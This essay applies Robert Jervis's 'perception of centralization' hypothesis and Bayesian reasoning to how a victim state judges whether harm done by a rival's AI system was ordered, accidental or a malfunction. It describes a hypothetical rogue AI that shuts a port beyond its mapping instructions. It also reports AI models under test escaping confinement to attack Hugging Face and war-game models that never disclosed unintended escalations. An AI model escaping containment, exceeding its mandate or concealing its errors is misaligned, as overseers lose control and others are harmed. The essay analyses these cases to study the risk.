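# The tendency to see an adversary's actions as centrally planned, and what it means for AI malfunctions

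## The claim and the two mistakes a victim can make

Perception of centralization is the tendency to see another actor's behaviour as more centralized, planned and coordinated than it is. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed it in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) as one of several ways governments misjudge each other. Most of the evidence concerns people and states, but the tendency also matters for AI. An AI system used by a military or intelligence service may do harm that no government decided on, and the government that suffers the harm then has to judge whether another government intended it.

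Take an invented case. State A's cyber command runs an AI system that maps the computer networks of its rival, state B. One night the system shuts down the cranes and gates at B's largest container port, and for four days no ship can unload. A's foreign ministry says that nobody ordered it. A is the acting state, the one whose forces, agents or AI did the harm, and B is the victim state. B's investigators can trace the shutdown to A's system. From the port they cannot see which of these things happened on A's side:

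| What happened in state A | Who wanted the port shut | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership decided to shut the port and is lying about it. | The leadership | Ordered act |
| An officer turned the system on the port without the leadership's approval. | One officer | Unauthorized act |
| A technician loaded the target list from an exercise into the live system, which then worked as designed. | Nobody | Accident |
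| A software error made the system repeat a harmless probe until the port's controllers crashed. | Nobody | Technical fault |
| The system had instructions only to map the network, and shut the port in pursuit of a goal that its operators had not set. | No person | Rogue AI |

An ordered act is one that the acting state's leadership decided on, and an unauthorized act is one that subordinates carried out without the leadership's order. A malfunction is harmful behaviour by a machine that its operators neither ordered nor wanted, whatever the technical cause. This includes technical faults and the behaviour of a rogue AI, which is an AI system that pursues a goal its operators did not set or acts outside the limits they set. The accident was a human error and not a malfunction, because the machine did what the technician told it to do.

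Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish malfunctions that are misalignment (roughly, the AI has the wrong aims) from "pure malfunctions". They also found that writers on AI use the phrase "loss of control" for quite different things. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal applies it to a system that merely exceeds its intended scope. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, reserves it for systems outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. In defence documents it can mean that an adversary has seized a weapon. So if A told B that it had "lost control" of its system, B's analysts would still have to consider most of the possibilities in the table.

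Rogue AI has already done damage. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by New Vision, says that in mid-July two OpenAI models under test left their confined environment, which the developers had not anticipated, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In November Google reported an attack that also ran without human intervention but had people behind it. *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), from the Ukrainian-language outlet Інше ТВ, says that hackers who wrote their technical notes in Russian set up AI agents that compared software before and after security patches, found the weaknesses and built the tools to exploit them. They targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither report identifies a government as the attacker, but together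 they matter for the port because they show that an AI can act entirely alone in an attack that somebody ordered.

Some cases will be mixed. Suppose A's leaders ordered the mapping, knew that the system sometimes overstepped, and ran it anyway. In that case, they ordered the intrusion but not the shutdown. B may still be furious and demand compensation, since it can hold A responsible for the damage without believing that A's leaders wanted it.

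### What Jervis claimed

Jervis's ninth hypothesis is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". A set of student notes, the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, paraphrases his later book with "planned" in place of "disciplined". He meant both that actors fit too many separate events into one pattern and that they overestimate the other side's internal unity. He attributed much of this to unfamiliarity with how the other side makes decisions. He also saw the tendency within states. In labour disputes, each side may wrongly believe that a head office controls the other, and Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives each tend to think the other party is more disciplined.

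His example of an unauthorized act comes from the late 1880s, when Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy. The acting state can therefore be wrong about its own side. A might sincerely say that nobody ordered the shutdown and still be mistaken, if an officer did it and kept quiet.

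The same article's eighth hypothesis is a separate claim that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. An official in B who thinks "they hate us, so they did this" reaches the same verdict as one who thinks "nothing happens over there without an order", but only the second shows perception of centralization. Much of the evidence is consistent with either line of reasoning.

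How far this extends to machines is an open question. Jervis was writing about governments whose departments bargain with each other and whose representatives ignore instructions. Faulty software can also make a state act against its leaders' wishes. Observers might find a malfunction easier or harder to believe in than a disobedient officer, and the 1968 article contains no evidence either way.

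### The two mistakes

B can make two mistakes. One is reading a malfunction as policy, which means treating an accident, an unauthorized act or a malfunction as ordered. B then retaliates for an attack that A's leaders never decided on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a remark by Meserole, from a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command, that such a situation would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. This is an informed opinion about something that has not yet happened. An essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine on the nuclear-war novel *Red Alert* argues that accidents do not cause war, and that what matters is what governments decide after one occurs.

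The opposite mistake is excusing an ordered act, which means treating it as an accident, an unauthorized act or a malfunction. A then keeps whatever it gained from the port's four-day closure and learns that blaming bad software works.

Washington and Beijing have begun to prepare for such incidents. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, and that the wider dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstanding (Report news agency, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). A notice sent through the channel might keep B from making the first mistake, but it might also lead B to make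 the second, because a state that had ordered the attack could send the same notice.

Better access to the other side's papers does not remove the difficulty. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, recalls a historian's remark that even the most anti-Russian minister in Disraeli's cabinet would have calmed down if he could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But a government that knows its rival is reading its telegrams can write them to influence the rival, so the rival has reason to discount them. The victim would have the same reason to discount any system logs that A handed over.

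### What would show a bias

If B concludes that A ordered the shutdown and the archives prove B wrong decades later, the mistake alone is not evidence of bias. Jervis's 1968 article uses an example from vision. A nearby golf ball, a baseball further away and a basketball further still can all produce the same pattern on the retina of an observer using one eye, and nobody would call a wrong guess between them a distortion. He argued that evidence about other governments' intentions is very often like this, and that the evidence available at the time may have supported the wrong view at least as well as the right one.

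A bias shows up as a pattern across many judgements. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), part of the CIA, defines a cognitive bias as a mental error that is "consistent and predictable", and distinguishes it from errors caused by self-interest or an organisation's outlook. To detect one, an analyst would therefore collect many incidents and see which way the errors lean.

Even a lopsided count of errors can arise without bias, though. If most past incidents of a certain kind were ordered, a careful government that cannot tell ordered acts from unordered ones will guess "ordered" every time, and its only errors will be unordered acts it took for ordered ones. The same pattern can appear when one mistake is more harmful than the other. Jervis acknowledged that a government may judge a needless spiral of tension, weighted by its probability, to be less harmful than trusting a state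 that proves hostile. Correcting its suspicions would not serve that government's own values.

The harm each mistake could do should affect B's actions more than its beliefs. B can cut A's access to its networks and put its other ports on alert while still thinking a software fault is the more likely explanation. Officials go wrong if they move from acting as though A meant to do it to believing that A meant to. Jervis observed that decision-makers often feel they are playing it safe when they believe the other state is hostile, as well as acting as though it were.

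A victim state is biased towards reading malfunctions as policy if its errors lean that way more than is justified by the available evidence and the harm each kind of error would do. It is biased towards excusing ordered acts if its errors lean too far the other way. A government can be biased and still reach correct verdicts, because one that blames the rival's leadership for everything will be right whenever the leadership was responsible. Jervis made this point about Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler but fitted each Nazi action to his existing view in much the same way as Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong.

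### Why this is hard to establish

To apply the test, a researcher needs to know what A's leaders decided and what B's leaders believed. Governments hide both, and the record of A's decision is in secret archives. Jervis thought in 1988 that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even with all the relevant records open.

B's beliefs are no easier to establish, because leaders say things in public that they do not believe. A government that privately suspects a software fault may call the shutdown an attack to win support for sanctions. Another may be sure that A gave the order but publicly accept that it was an accident to avoid a fight. Jervis's example is from 1914, when the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made well-known gloomy predictions about the war. It remains unclear whether these reflected their considered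 judgements. Jervis adds that a leader may act without a definite view and form one afterwards to fit what he has done.

Mistakes are even harder to identify when judgments are expressed as probabilities. If B's intelligence chief puts the chance of an order at nine in ten and there was no order, the estimate may still have been sound. Only a long run of comparable cases could show that it wasn't, and such runs are rare in international politics.

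The cases that reach the literature are a skewed sample because, as Jervis says, historians and political scientists study conflict more than peaceful dealings. The literature tends to leave out incidents like that of 13 November 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for about four hours after a telecommunications failure. The disruption delayed or cancelled more than 15,000 flights, according to Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026), and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, remarked that "a lot of people are making that jump" to a cyberattack. Mullin himself said on the day that there was no indication of an attack, though he declined to rule one out, as Rediff reported in *No threat behind grounding of flights* (2026). The preliminary findings point to a contractor installing a router in Arkansas,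 as Rahmanan (2026) recounts in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*. Officials had an easier task than B would have, since the equipment was on American soil and they could inspect it. Still, a collection of historic misjudgements would leave this case out, and a researcher who counted only such collections would conclude that governments nearly always jump to blaming an attack.

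### The kinds of evidence

No single method gets round all of these obstacles, and each has a different blind spot.

- Theory gives reasons to expect the tendency and suggests where it should be strongest. It cannot establish that the tendency exists.
- Probability sets the standard, meaning how readily a victim ought to believe in a malfunction. It is no guide to what victims do believe.
- Diplomatic and military cases can establish that governments have made these mistakes with real stakes. Because of the skewed sample they cannot show how often.
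- In laboratory experiments the researcher controls the evidence and can isolate a cause. The stakes are small, and a result describes a group's tendency without settling how any one person will think, as the Center for the Study of Intelligence cautions. It nonetheless thought such findings applied to intelligence analysts, since most of the studies it relied on had tested experts such as physicians and chess masters.
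- Surveys record how large numbers of people judge an incident that a researcher describes to them, which is some distance from what a cabinet would do.
- In war games the designer knows whether an act was ordered, and that removes the problem of the archives. The players know that nobody will die.
- Reports of computer intrusions come closest to the port, and investigators sometimes identify the culprit later. Victims choose which intrusions to disclose and what to say about them.

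We can try the test on a war-game result. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises with AI models as the players, in which the game sometimes escalated a move beyond what the player had intended. These accidents occurred in 18 of 21 games, on 46 turns in all. Each time, the model whose move had been escalated was privately informed and prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever said explicitly that the escalation was unintended. The opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. *AI Arms and Influence* calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

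That label overstates the result. The opponents saw an escalation with no explanation, and a fair-minded player might have made the same guess, particularly if most escalations in these games were deliberate. The players were also language models, so the result is weak evidence about how cabinets behave. To test whether the models themselves were biased, one would have to compare how often they suspected an accident with how often the game had produced one.

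## Theory: why one government sees a single plan behind another's acts

In Jervis's explanation, officials see another government's finished policy but not the drafts, quarrels between ministries or misread instructions behind it. They find it simpler, he wrote, to construct a rational explanation for what they see, even though they know that such an explanation could not account for their own government's policies.

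In the port example, B's officials see that the cranes stopped and that A's system stopped them. Suppose A and B were quarrelling over fishing rights that week. An analyst in B could quickly work out why A would want the port closed. The closure hurts B's exporters, who will then press B's negotiators to settle. This may be right. But if the system had shut down a railway or a refinery, the analyst could have found an equally good reason for that, because almost anything a rival breaks in B would help the rival somehow. The same analyst would reject such a tidy account of B's own fishing policy, having watched the fisheries minister give up half of it in exchange for a new harbour in his constituency.

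The analyst knows how governments work but doesn't apply that knowledge to A. A lack of information about A should leave B's officials unsure who stopped the cranes, but it doesn't explain why they lean towards an order. They may do so because they prefer simple explanations. Yuqi (2021), in *preception and misperception in IP*, a set of notes on Jervis's later book, attributes the tendency to Occam's razor, because complicated causes are hard to think through and one leadership with one aim is easy. If that is right, people who know A's government well should show the tendency less than people who don't.

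Hypothesis 9 covers errors that can occur separately. One is to fit unrelated events into a pattern. Suppose A's coastguard detained a trawler from B on Monday because it had strayed into A's waters, and A's trade minister cancelled a visit on Wednesday because he had flu. Once the port shuts on Friday, the three events look like a campaign, which then seems to be evidence that A's leaders ordered the shutdown. Jervis thought people hesitate to admit, or even to see, that their theory doesn't explain a particular incident. An official could make this mistake even about a government that really was united.

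Another error is to overestimate that unity. Jervis thought outsiders make too little allowance for bargaining, for misunderstandings inside the other government and for subordinates who do not follow instructions. He cited Andrew Marshall's criticism that Western explanations of the Soviet military posture left out bargaining. Jervis's article contains a good example of an internal misunderstanding, though he used it to support a different hypothesis. In November 1941 Washington told General Short, at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage. A foreign agent who watched Short's men guard against saboteurs could easily have mistaken their precautions for evidence of what Washington expected.

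Some governments may be more prone than others to see a single plan behind another state's acts. Jervis cited Nathan Leites's study of Bolshevism for the view that Soviet leaders seemed to believe, as a conscious doctrine, that nothing is accidental. A victim state with such a doctrine could conclude that A had closed its port on purpose without any mental shortcut.

### The neighbouring hypotheses

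Four more of Jervis's fourteen hypotheses bear on the port.

| Hypothesis | What Jervis claimed | What might follow in the port case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Actions often do not turn out as planned, and the actor does not realize what impression they give | A does not see that it has anything to explain |
| 8 | Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are | B thinks A wishes it harm |
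| 9 | Actors see others as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than they are | B thinks A's leaders gave the order |
| 10 | A state tends to take the other's foreign ministry for its whole government | B accepts the ministry's statement that nobody gave an order |
| 11 | An actor whom another's action harms tends to believe that harm was the purpose | B thinks its port was the target |

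Jervis illustrates Hypothesis 7 with the Samoa dispute of the 1880s. Washington and Berlin each misjudged their own agents as well as the other side's, and both errors added to the suspicion. If Berlin had known that its own agents were provoking the Americans, it might have seen the American protests as fair complaints. Jervis argued that in such a case, each side believes the other is mistaking its friendly policy for a hostile one.

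His other example for Hypothesis 7 is closer to the port case, because nobody disobeyed. It comes from George Quester's study of the first eighteen months of the Second World War, when Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to keep bombing within limits. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the enemy could see them too. The attempt failed partly because neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither side realized what its raids were doing on the ground. The equipment caused part of the gap between what leaders wanted and what the enemy experienced. A's leaders could be similarly unaware of what their system has done. If they believe that it only maps networks, they may begin by denying that it touched the port, and B will remember the false denial.

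The evidence for Hypothesis 8 is thinner. Jervis had the impression that statesmen more often wrongly suspect a plot than miss a real one, but he offered no count, and historians' focus on conflict could have given him that impression. He did give reasons to expect the tendency. Some parts of a bureaucracy see suspicion as their job, and people who do not feel threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. B's officials might therefore never consider that A was mapping their port's network because it was afraid of B.

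Hypothesis 11 concerns the purpose of an act, whereas Hypothesis 9 concerns who decided on it. Under Hypothesis 11, actors take credit when others do what they want, but when the other side does harm, they look to its motives. Jervis illustrates the credit-taking with George Kennan's history of American representatives in revolutionary Russia, who protested to the Bolsheviks about several actions and, when the Bolsheviks changed course, thought their own influence was the cause. In his 1988 essay, Jervis added that when behaviour is both unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread the other state's motives, and rarely that they misread the situation it faced. In the port case, B could check whether A's system had also jammed cranes elsewhere that night. If it had done so in five countries, including one of A's allies, the idea that A was aiming at B would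 become much less plausible.

The tendency described in Hypothesis 10 can instead lead B to excuse an act that A's leaders ordered. A state gets most of its information about another government from that government's foreign ministry, so it tends to treat the ministry's position as the government's. In Jervis's example from 1918, the Allies wrongly thought Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so. States that asked German diplomats about Nazi foreign policy often got a misleading answer, because those diplomats either did not know Hitler's plans or disliked them. Jervis noted that the Germans and the Japanese sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors on purpose, to deceive their enemies more effectively. So A's foreign ministry might sincerely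 tell B that nobody ordered the shutdown, because A's leaders had lied to the ministry. B would then believe the ministry because it wrongly assumed that A's government was unified, the same mistake that in other cases leads it to blame A's leaders.

Once B has a theory of the shutdown, new evidence may do little to change its mind. Jervis's last hypothesis is that actors overlook how often the evidence for their theory fits another theory just as well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the blockade into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, though it was equally consistent with the invasion that followed. Similarly, a shutdown during a fishing dispute is consistent with a deliberate order, but if the dispute had been running for a year, it is about as consistent with a software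 fault.

### Unions and congressmen

Jervis briefly discusses parallels from labour disputes and the House of Representatives, which he took from other people's books. The congressional case is better evidence than it looks, because a researcher can detect a mistake without measuring how united either party is. If each party thinks the other is more united, at least one of them is wrong. The labour case lacks this advantage, since the company's headquarters and the union's might both really be giving orders. Researchers could try the congressional comparison on rival states by asking officials in each which government has tighter control of its armed forces.

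Congress is also a slightly awkward case for Jervis's explanation. Members of the House know how an American party works, because they belong to one, and they meet their opponents every day, but they don't see the other party's private meetings. It seems that knowing how such organizations work in general is not enough to remove the tendency, and that an observer needs to have seen members of the particular organization disagree with each other.

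According to Yuqi's notes, the political scientist Tang Shiping objects that Jervis relies heavily on domestic cases and so partly neglects the effect of international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. The objection has some force here, because a government that overlooks a rival's plan may lose a war and have no court to go to afterwards, which gives it a reason for suspicion that a congressman who risks losing a vote lacks. If the tendency exists in Congress, anarchy is not necessary for it, but evidence from the House of Representatives cannot show how strong it is between states.

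### What the 1976 chapter added

Jervis gave the idea a chapter, "Perceptions of Centralization", in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, reissued in 2017 with a long new preface). Domsalla quotes the chapter's main statements in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*. They widen the list of things observers overlook to include accidents, coincidences, unintended consequences, confusion, stupidity and small causes with large effects. A few lines of faulty code that close a port would be one such cause. The wider list makes the theory easier to apply to machines, because an accident does not require a disobedient subordinate.

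According to the chapter, decision-makers who imagine this unity overestimate both how much their counterparts in the other government know and how fully those counterparts control every part of it. Jervis's 1968 article gives an example of the first mistake. Americans who knew about the secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet statements than Americans who did not. But Jervis thought they might also have misread other statements by assuming that the Soviet official who sent them knew about the flights. Likewise, B's diplomats could hear a threat in an offhand remark about shipping by A's ambassador, who had not yet been told about the port.

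Decision-makers also misjudge their own government, according to another statement that Domsalla quotes. They know that their state's policies come out of bargaining, but they overestimate how faithfully its agents carry those policies out. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, they assume that the agents did as they were told. B's analyst therefore understands how B makes decisions but is too optimistic about how well its orders are followed. Her experience at home could correct the idea that A's policy must have a single purpose, but it would do much less to correct the idea that A's cyber command obeys orders.

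Yuqi lists two special cases from the chapter: states outside an alliance overestimate its unity more than its members do, and hostile blocs each overestimate the other's unity. The argument from unfamiliarity predicts the first case, since members witness the alliance's quarrels. If an ally of A had built the mapping system, B would probably assume that A and its ally had planned the shutdown together.

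According to Yuqi's notes, the chapter says the consequences are misleading conclusions, less effective policy and "illusory incompatibility", a conflict of aims that does not exist. In the port case, B might infer a plan to strangle its trade, though nobody made one, and brace for an attack on its second port that never comes. It might threaten A's president with sanctions unless the attacks stop, but he cannot call off something he never ordered, and B would take the next glitch for defiance. B's cabinet could end up convinced that the two countries cannot both prosper.

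The mistake can also have a welcome result. In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis says that the US Navy's harassment of Soviet submarines during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was unauthorized and probably helped convince the Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. He does not say how they explained the harassment. They might have thought that President Kennedy had ordered it and was willing to take such risks, or that he had lost control of his navy. Either thought would have been frightening. Likewise, learning that A's system had gone rogue might not calm B.

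According to the same article, there is neither good theory nor solid evidence on whether a reputation for boldness attaches to a leader, a regime or a country. If reputations attach to countries, B's mistaken verdict on the port could shape how B reads A's conduct long after the leaders B blamed have left office.

### Allison's models and Heuer's version

Jervis argues that observers are too quick to see a single rational plan behind a government's acts. Graham Allison's work on the Cuban missile crisis, which began to appear shortly after Jervis's article, describes three models for analyzing the same event, two of which don't assume such a plan. In the rational actor model, a government is one decision-maker with goals, and the analyst asks what it hoped to gain. In the organizational model, an act is the output of large organizations that follow routines. In the governmental politics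 model, it is the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and different amounts of power.

Allison's best-known illustration is the missile sites that Soviet crews built in Cuba without camouflage. An analyst looking for a purpose has to wonder whether Moscow wanted the Americans to find them. The organizational explanation is that the crews built the sites as they did at home, without camouflage. In the port case, B would use the same model to ask about the routines of A's cyber command. Perhaps it tests new software only on copies of A's own ports, whose cranes use different controllers.

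The models are possible explanations, and they do not predict which one a frightened cabinet will choose. Jervis's hypothesis predicts that its errors will lean towards the first model. People who know the other two can still be wrong. Allison and Zelikow's *Essence of Decision* opens with a passage from Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed that men of letters who write history without taking part in public affairs always find general causes, while politicians who live among daily events put everything down to particular incidents and their own manoeuvring. He presumed that both were equally deceived. An experienced official in B who knows every feud in A's cyber command might mistake a shutdown ordered by A's president for an officer's intrigue.

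None of the three models quite fits a malfunction. The organizational model comes closest, because it can explain why a faulty system was running that night and why nobody was watching it. It is less useful for explaining why the system chose the cranes.

Richards Heuer brought Jervis's idea to intelligence analysts in a book published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence in 1999. He described a bias towards seeing the actions of other governments as the intended result of central direction and planning, and he related it to a broader preference for causal explanations over chance. As an example of that preference, he described wartime Londoners who developed theories about the pattern of German bombing and chose where to live accordingly, although the hits turned out to be almost random. He also thought that people expect large effects to have large causes, and that this expectation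 and the bias towards central direction together explain why conspiracy theories persuade. Heuer quoted Jervis when he set out the bias, so his agreement is not independent evidence for it. He added a judgement from inside the profession that analysts need the warning, and he pointed out that an analyst who overrates a foreign government's coherence will also overrate his own ability to predict it.

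### Which steps carry over to a machine

The argument's starting point applies even more strongly to AI than to governments. B sees what A's system did but not the computation behind it, and the people who run the system may not be able to follow the computation either. When an officer disobeys, somebody on A's side knows what happened, even if he keeps quiet, but perhaps nobody knows when an AI oversteps. A's spokesman may truthfully say for a week that his government is still trying to understand the incident. B's officials, who assume that a government can find out who gave an order, will think A is preparing a cover story.

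The next step, in which the observer constructs a rational account, also carries over. Jervis was worried about plans that observers imagine behind muddle and coincidence, but a rogue AI, which he had no reason to consider, may have a real plan. If the system picked the busiest night and disabled the backups before it stopped the cranes, B's investigators would be right that something intelligent had planned the attack and wrong only about what it was. Signs of skill and coordination can therefore help rule out a simple software fault, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a rogue AI's attack from one that a government ordered.

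The assumption that agents do as they are told may be stronger for machines than for people. People know that employees can have their own ideas, but most still think of software as doing what its programmer wrote. Farnam Street's *A great passage from Erik Hollnagel‘s Barriers And Accident Prevention* quotes Hollnagel, a safety researcher, who argues that people are extremely reluctant to accept that something happened by chance. One good reason, he says, is that we build technological systems to behave deterministically, and therefore reliably, so we are justified in looking for a cause when one fails. His argument explains why B would insist on a cause for the shutdown, but B could look for that cause in a programming error or in a decision by A's cabinet.

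Some parts of the theory apply only to human subordinates. A mapping program has no constituency to please and does not bargain with other ministries, so B cannot misread the program by underestimating those pressures on it. The people around the program still bargain over when to deploy it and how much testing to skip. An AI can also misunderstand instructions much as a human subordinate can. If it takes "map the network" as permission to test every switch, it has made something like General Short's mistake.

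The step about experience at home is the weakest when the theory is applied to machines. Jervis's officials could in principle have corrected themselves by thinking about their own government. B's ministers can do the same if their own AI systems have misbehaved, but not if they have only watched successful demonstrations. The theory therefore predicts that victim states that have had AI failures of their own will be slower to mistake a malfunction for deliberate policy. Jervis's writings do not test this prediction, since all his examples concern people or the inaccurate bombers of 1940.

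### The case for treating a state as one actor

Even if most of this is right, B's analyst can still be defended, because treating a state as a single actor is often a good approximation. A navy does most things on orders, and ministries usually settle their disagreements before the ships sail. B can also apply the approximation to a government it knows little about, while Allison's other models require facts about A's routines and rivalries that B may never obtain. Finally, holding A's president responsible for everything that comes out of A gives him a reason to supervise his cyber command more closely.

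Jervis supplied part of this defence. He argued that nobody can interpret facts without a theory, that no theory accounts for all the evidence, and that too little rigidity can be as bad as too much. His example is the astronomer Lalande, who noticed in 1795 that a star had apparently moved, decided that this was unreasonable and crossed out the observation. The star was in fact the planet Neptune. Jervis nonetheless warned against condemning such behaviour too quickly, because scientists who dropped a well-supported theory at every odd reading would make no progress. An analyst in B who attributes one odd incident to A's usual policy is behaving much as Lalande did, and most of the time she will not be missing anything important.

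But an approximation can work well for a government's conduct over ten years and badly for one night. B can safely ignore the feuds in A's cyber command when predicting whether A will keep pressing its fishing claims. The approximation cannot help B decide whether A's leaders ordered the shutdown, because treating the state as one actor assumes that all its acts are authorized. B therefore cannot cite the model's conclusion as evidence of an order. The practical argument does not solve this problem, since B can hold A's president responsible without believing that he wanted the cranes to stop.

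The theory also has a further difficulty, because saying that "B" sees a single plan treats B as a single observer. Jervis warned in 1968 that states are not individuals and that the findings of psychology apply to organizations only with great care. B's engineers may suspect a fault while its generals suspect that the act was ordered, and the official verdict may depend on who briefs the prime minister first. Jervis's hypotheses describe decision-makers, so they can explain why the generals think as they do, but whether the generals prevail depends on bargaining inside B.

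## Probability: when disbelieving a malfunction is an error and when it is caution

B's engineers suspect a fault and its generals suspect an order. Who has the better case depends on how often governments order incidents like this one, and on how well the details fit each explanation. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

odds of a malfunction given the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

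The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of comparable incidents that were malfunctions. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is given a malfunction than given an order.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose there have been 100 intrusions by AI systems like A's, of which leaders ordered 80 and the other 20 were malfunctions. Suppose also that A's system had shut down the booking website of a municipal swimming pool instead of the port. If 10% of ordered acts and 60% of malfunctions hit militarily pointless targets like this one, the likelihood ratio is 6 in favor of a malfunction. The odds of a malfunction start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%. Counting gives the same answer, since 8 of the ordered acts and 12 of the malfunctions hit pointless targets, and 12 out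 of 20 is 60%.

A suspicious government that believes only 2% of such incidents are malfunctions would multiply odds of 2 to 98 by the same 6 and get 12 to 98, or about an 11% chance of a malfunction. A trusting government that puts the base rate at 60% would get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. All three governments gave the swimming pool the right weight, but their estimates differ widely because they started from different base rates.

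A vivid memory could produce a wrong base rate. Jervis argued in 1968 that Hitler's career did not change the probability that any given state faces an aggressor who must be met by force, but made decision-makers quicker to see one in ambiguous evidence. One notorious attack that A's leaders ordered could leave B with the 2% figure. A famous case of rogue AI, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, could push B towards 60%. The first case of a new kind of incident shows that it can happen, but is weak evidence of what share of incidents are of that kind.

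The port is an ordinary target that a hostile government might well choose. The remaining 90% of ordered acts and 40% of malfunctions involve ordinary targets, so the likelihood ratio is 4/9 and the evidence now counts against a malfunction. Starting from the true base rate of 20%, the probability of a malfunction falls to 10%. The trusting government still puts it at 40%.

### When to retaliate

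B also has to decide whether to retaliate. Let W be the harm from punishing a malfunction, L the harm from leaving an ordered attack unanswered, and p the probability that A's leaders gave the order. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W if B retaliates and p × L if it holds back, so retaliation is the better choice when p is greater than W/(W + L). If punishing a malfunction is three times as harmful as ignoring an ordered attack (W = 3, L = 1), B should retaliate only when it is more than 75% sure that A's leaders gave the order.

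Formal models of deterrence contain the same rule. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) derives a threshold of this form. It treats cases where a low-level commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wanted as misperception. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a state that suffers cyberattacks and cannot be certain who launched them. In one example, the state also needs to be 75% sure before it retaliates.

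With the threshold at 75%, the three governments behave as follows.

| Government | Base rate it assumes | Chance of malfunction, swimming pool | Chance of malfunction, port | What it does | Total cost over the 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2% | 11% | 1% | Retaliates over both | 60 |
| Accurate | 20% | 60% | 10% | Retaliates over the port only | 32 |
| Trusting | 60% | 90% | 40% | Retaliates over neither | 80 |

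The suspicious government misjudges the swimming pool case. It is 89% sure there was an order when the evidence supports only 40%, so it retaliates when it should have held back. The trusting government misjudges the port case, where it is only 60% sure there was an order and the evidence supports 90%.

The accurate government also makes mistakes. It punishes the 8 malfunctions that hit ordinary targets and excuses the 8 ordered acts that hit pointless ones. A researcher who later opened the archives would find that it had punished 40% of malfunctions and excused only 10% of ordered acts. This gap comes from the mix of incidents rather than from bias, because 72 of the 80 incidents at ordinary targets were ordered.

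B would struggle to compile a list of 100 comparable incidents, and its officials could argue for years about whether to count every intrusion by A, every failure of an AI system, or only those during a fishing dispute. But B doesn't need an exact base rate. Given these likelihood ratios and the harm each kind of error would do, the accurate government's policy is right for any base rate between about 5% and 43%, so officials don't have to agree on whether it is 15% or 30%.

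A more serious problem is that the example allows only two explanations, while real investigators often have more. When intruders broke into American computer systems in the Titan Rain episode, experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the culprits could also have been rogue Chinese civilians or another country posing as China. Evidence that an act was deliberate is therefore weaker evidence that a country's leaders ordered it. Suppose that disobedient officers, and not A's leaders, were behind 16 of the 80 acts in the example, and that they chose targets in the same proportions. B can still be 90% sure that the port shutdown was no malfunction, but the probability that A's leaders ordered it is only 72%, which is below the threshold. If punishing A for an officer's disobedience would do as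 much harm as punishing it for a malfunction, B should hold back.

### What a denial is worth

A's foreign ministry says that nobody gave an order. Suppose all innocent states and 95% of guilty ones would issue such a denial. The likelihood ratio is then 100/95, or about 1.05, so the denial raises the probability of a malfunction from 20% to 21%. B learns almost nothing from the denial, even if innocent states always issue one, because guilty states do so almost as often.

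A denial would be stronger evidence of a malfunction if guilty states often kept quiet. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) describes "unclaimed coercion", in which a state hurts an adversary to show its resolve and either denies involvement or makes no claim about who was responsible. IGCC's version of the essay includes the example of Moscow denying the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. If half of guilty states said nothing and every innocent state issued a denial, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the probability of a malfunction from 20% to 33%. A's silence would then look like strong evidence of guilt, even if A was still investigating.

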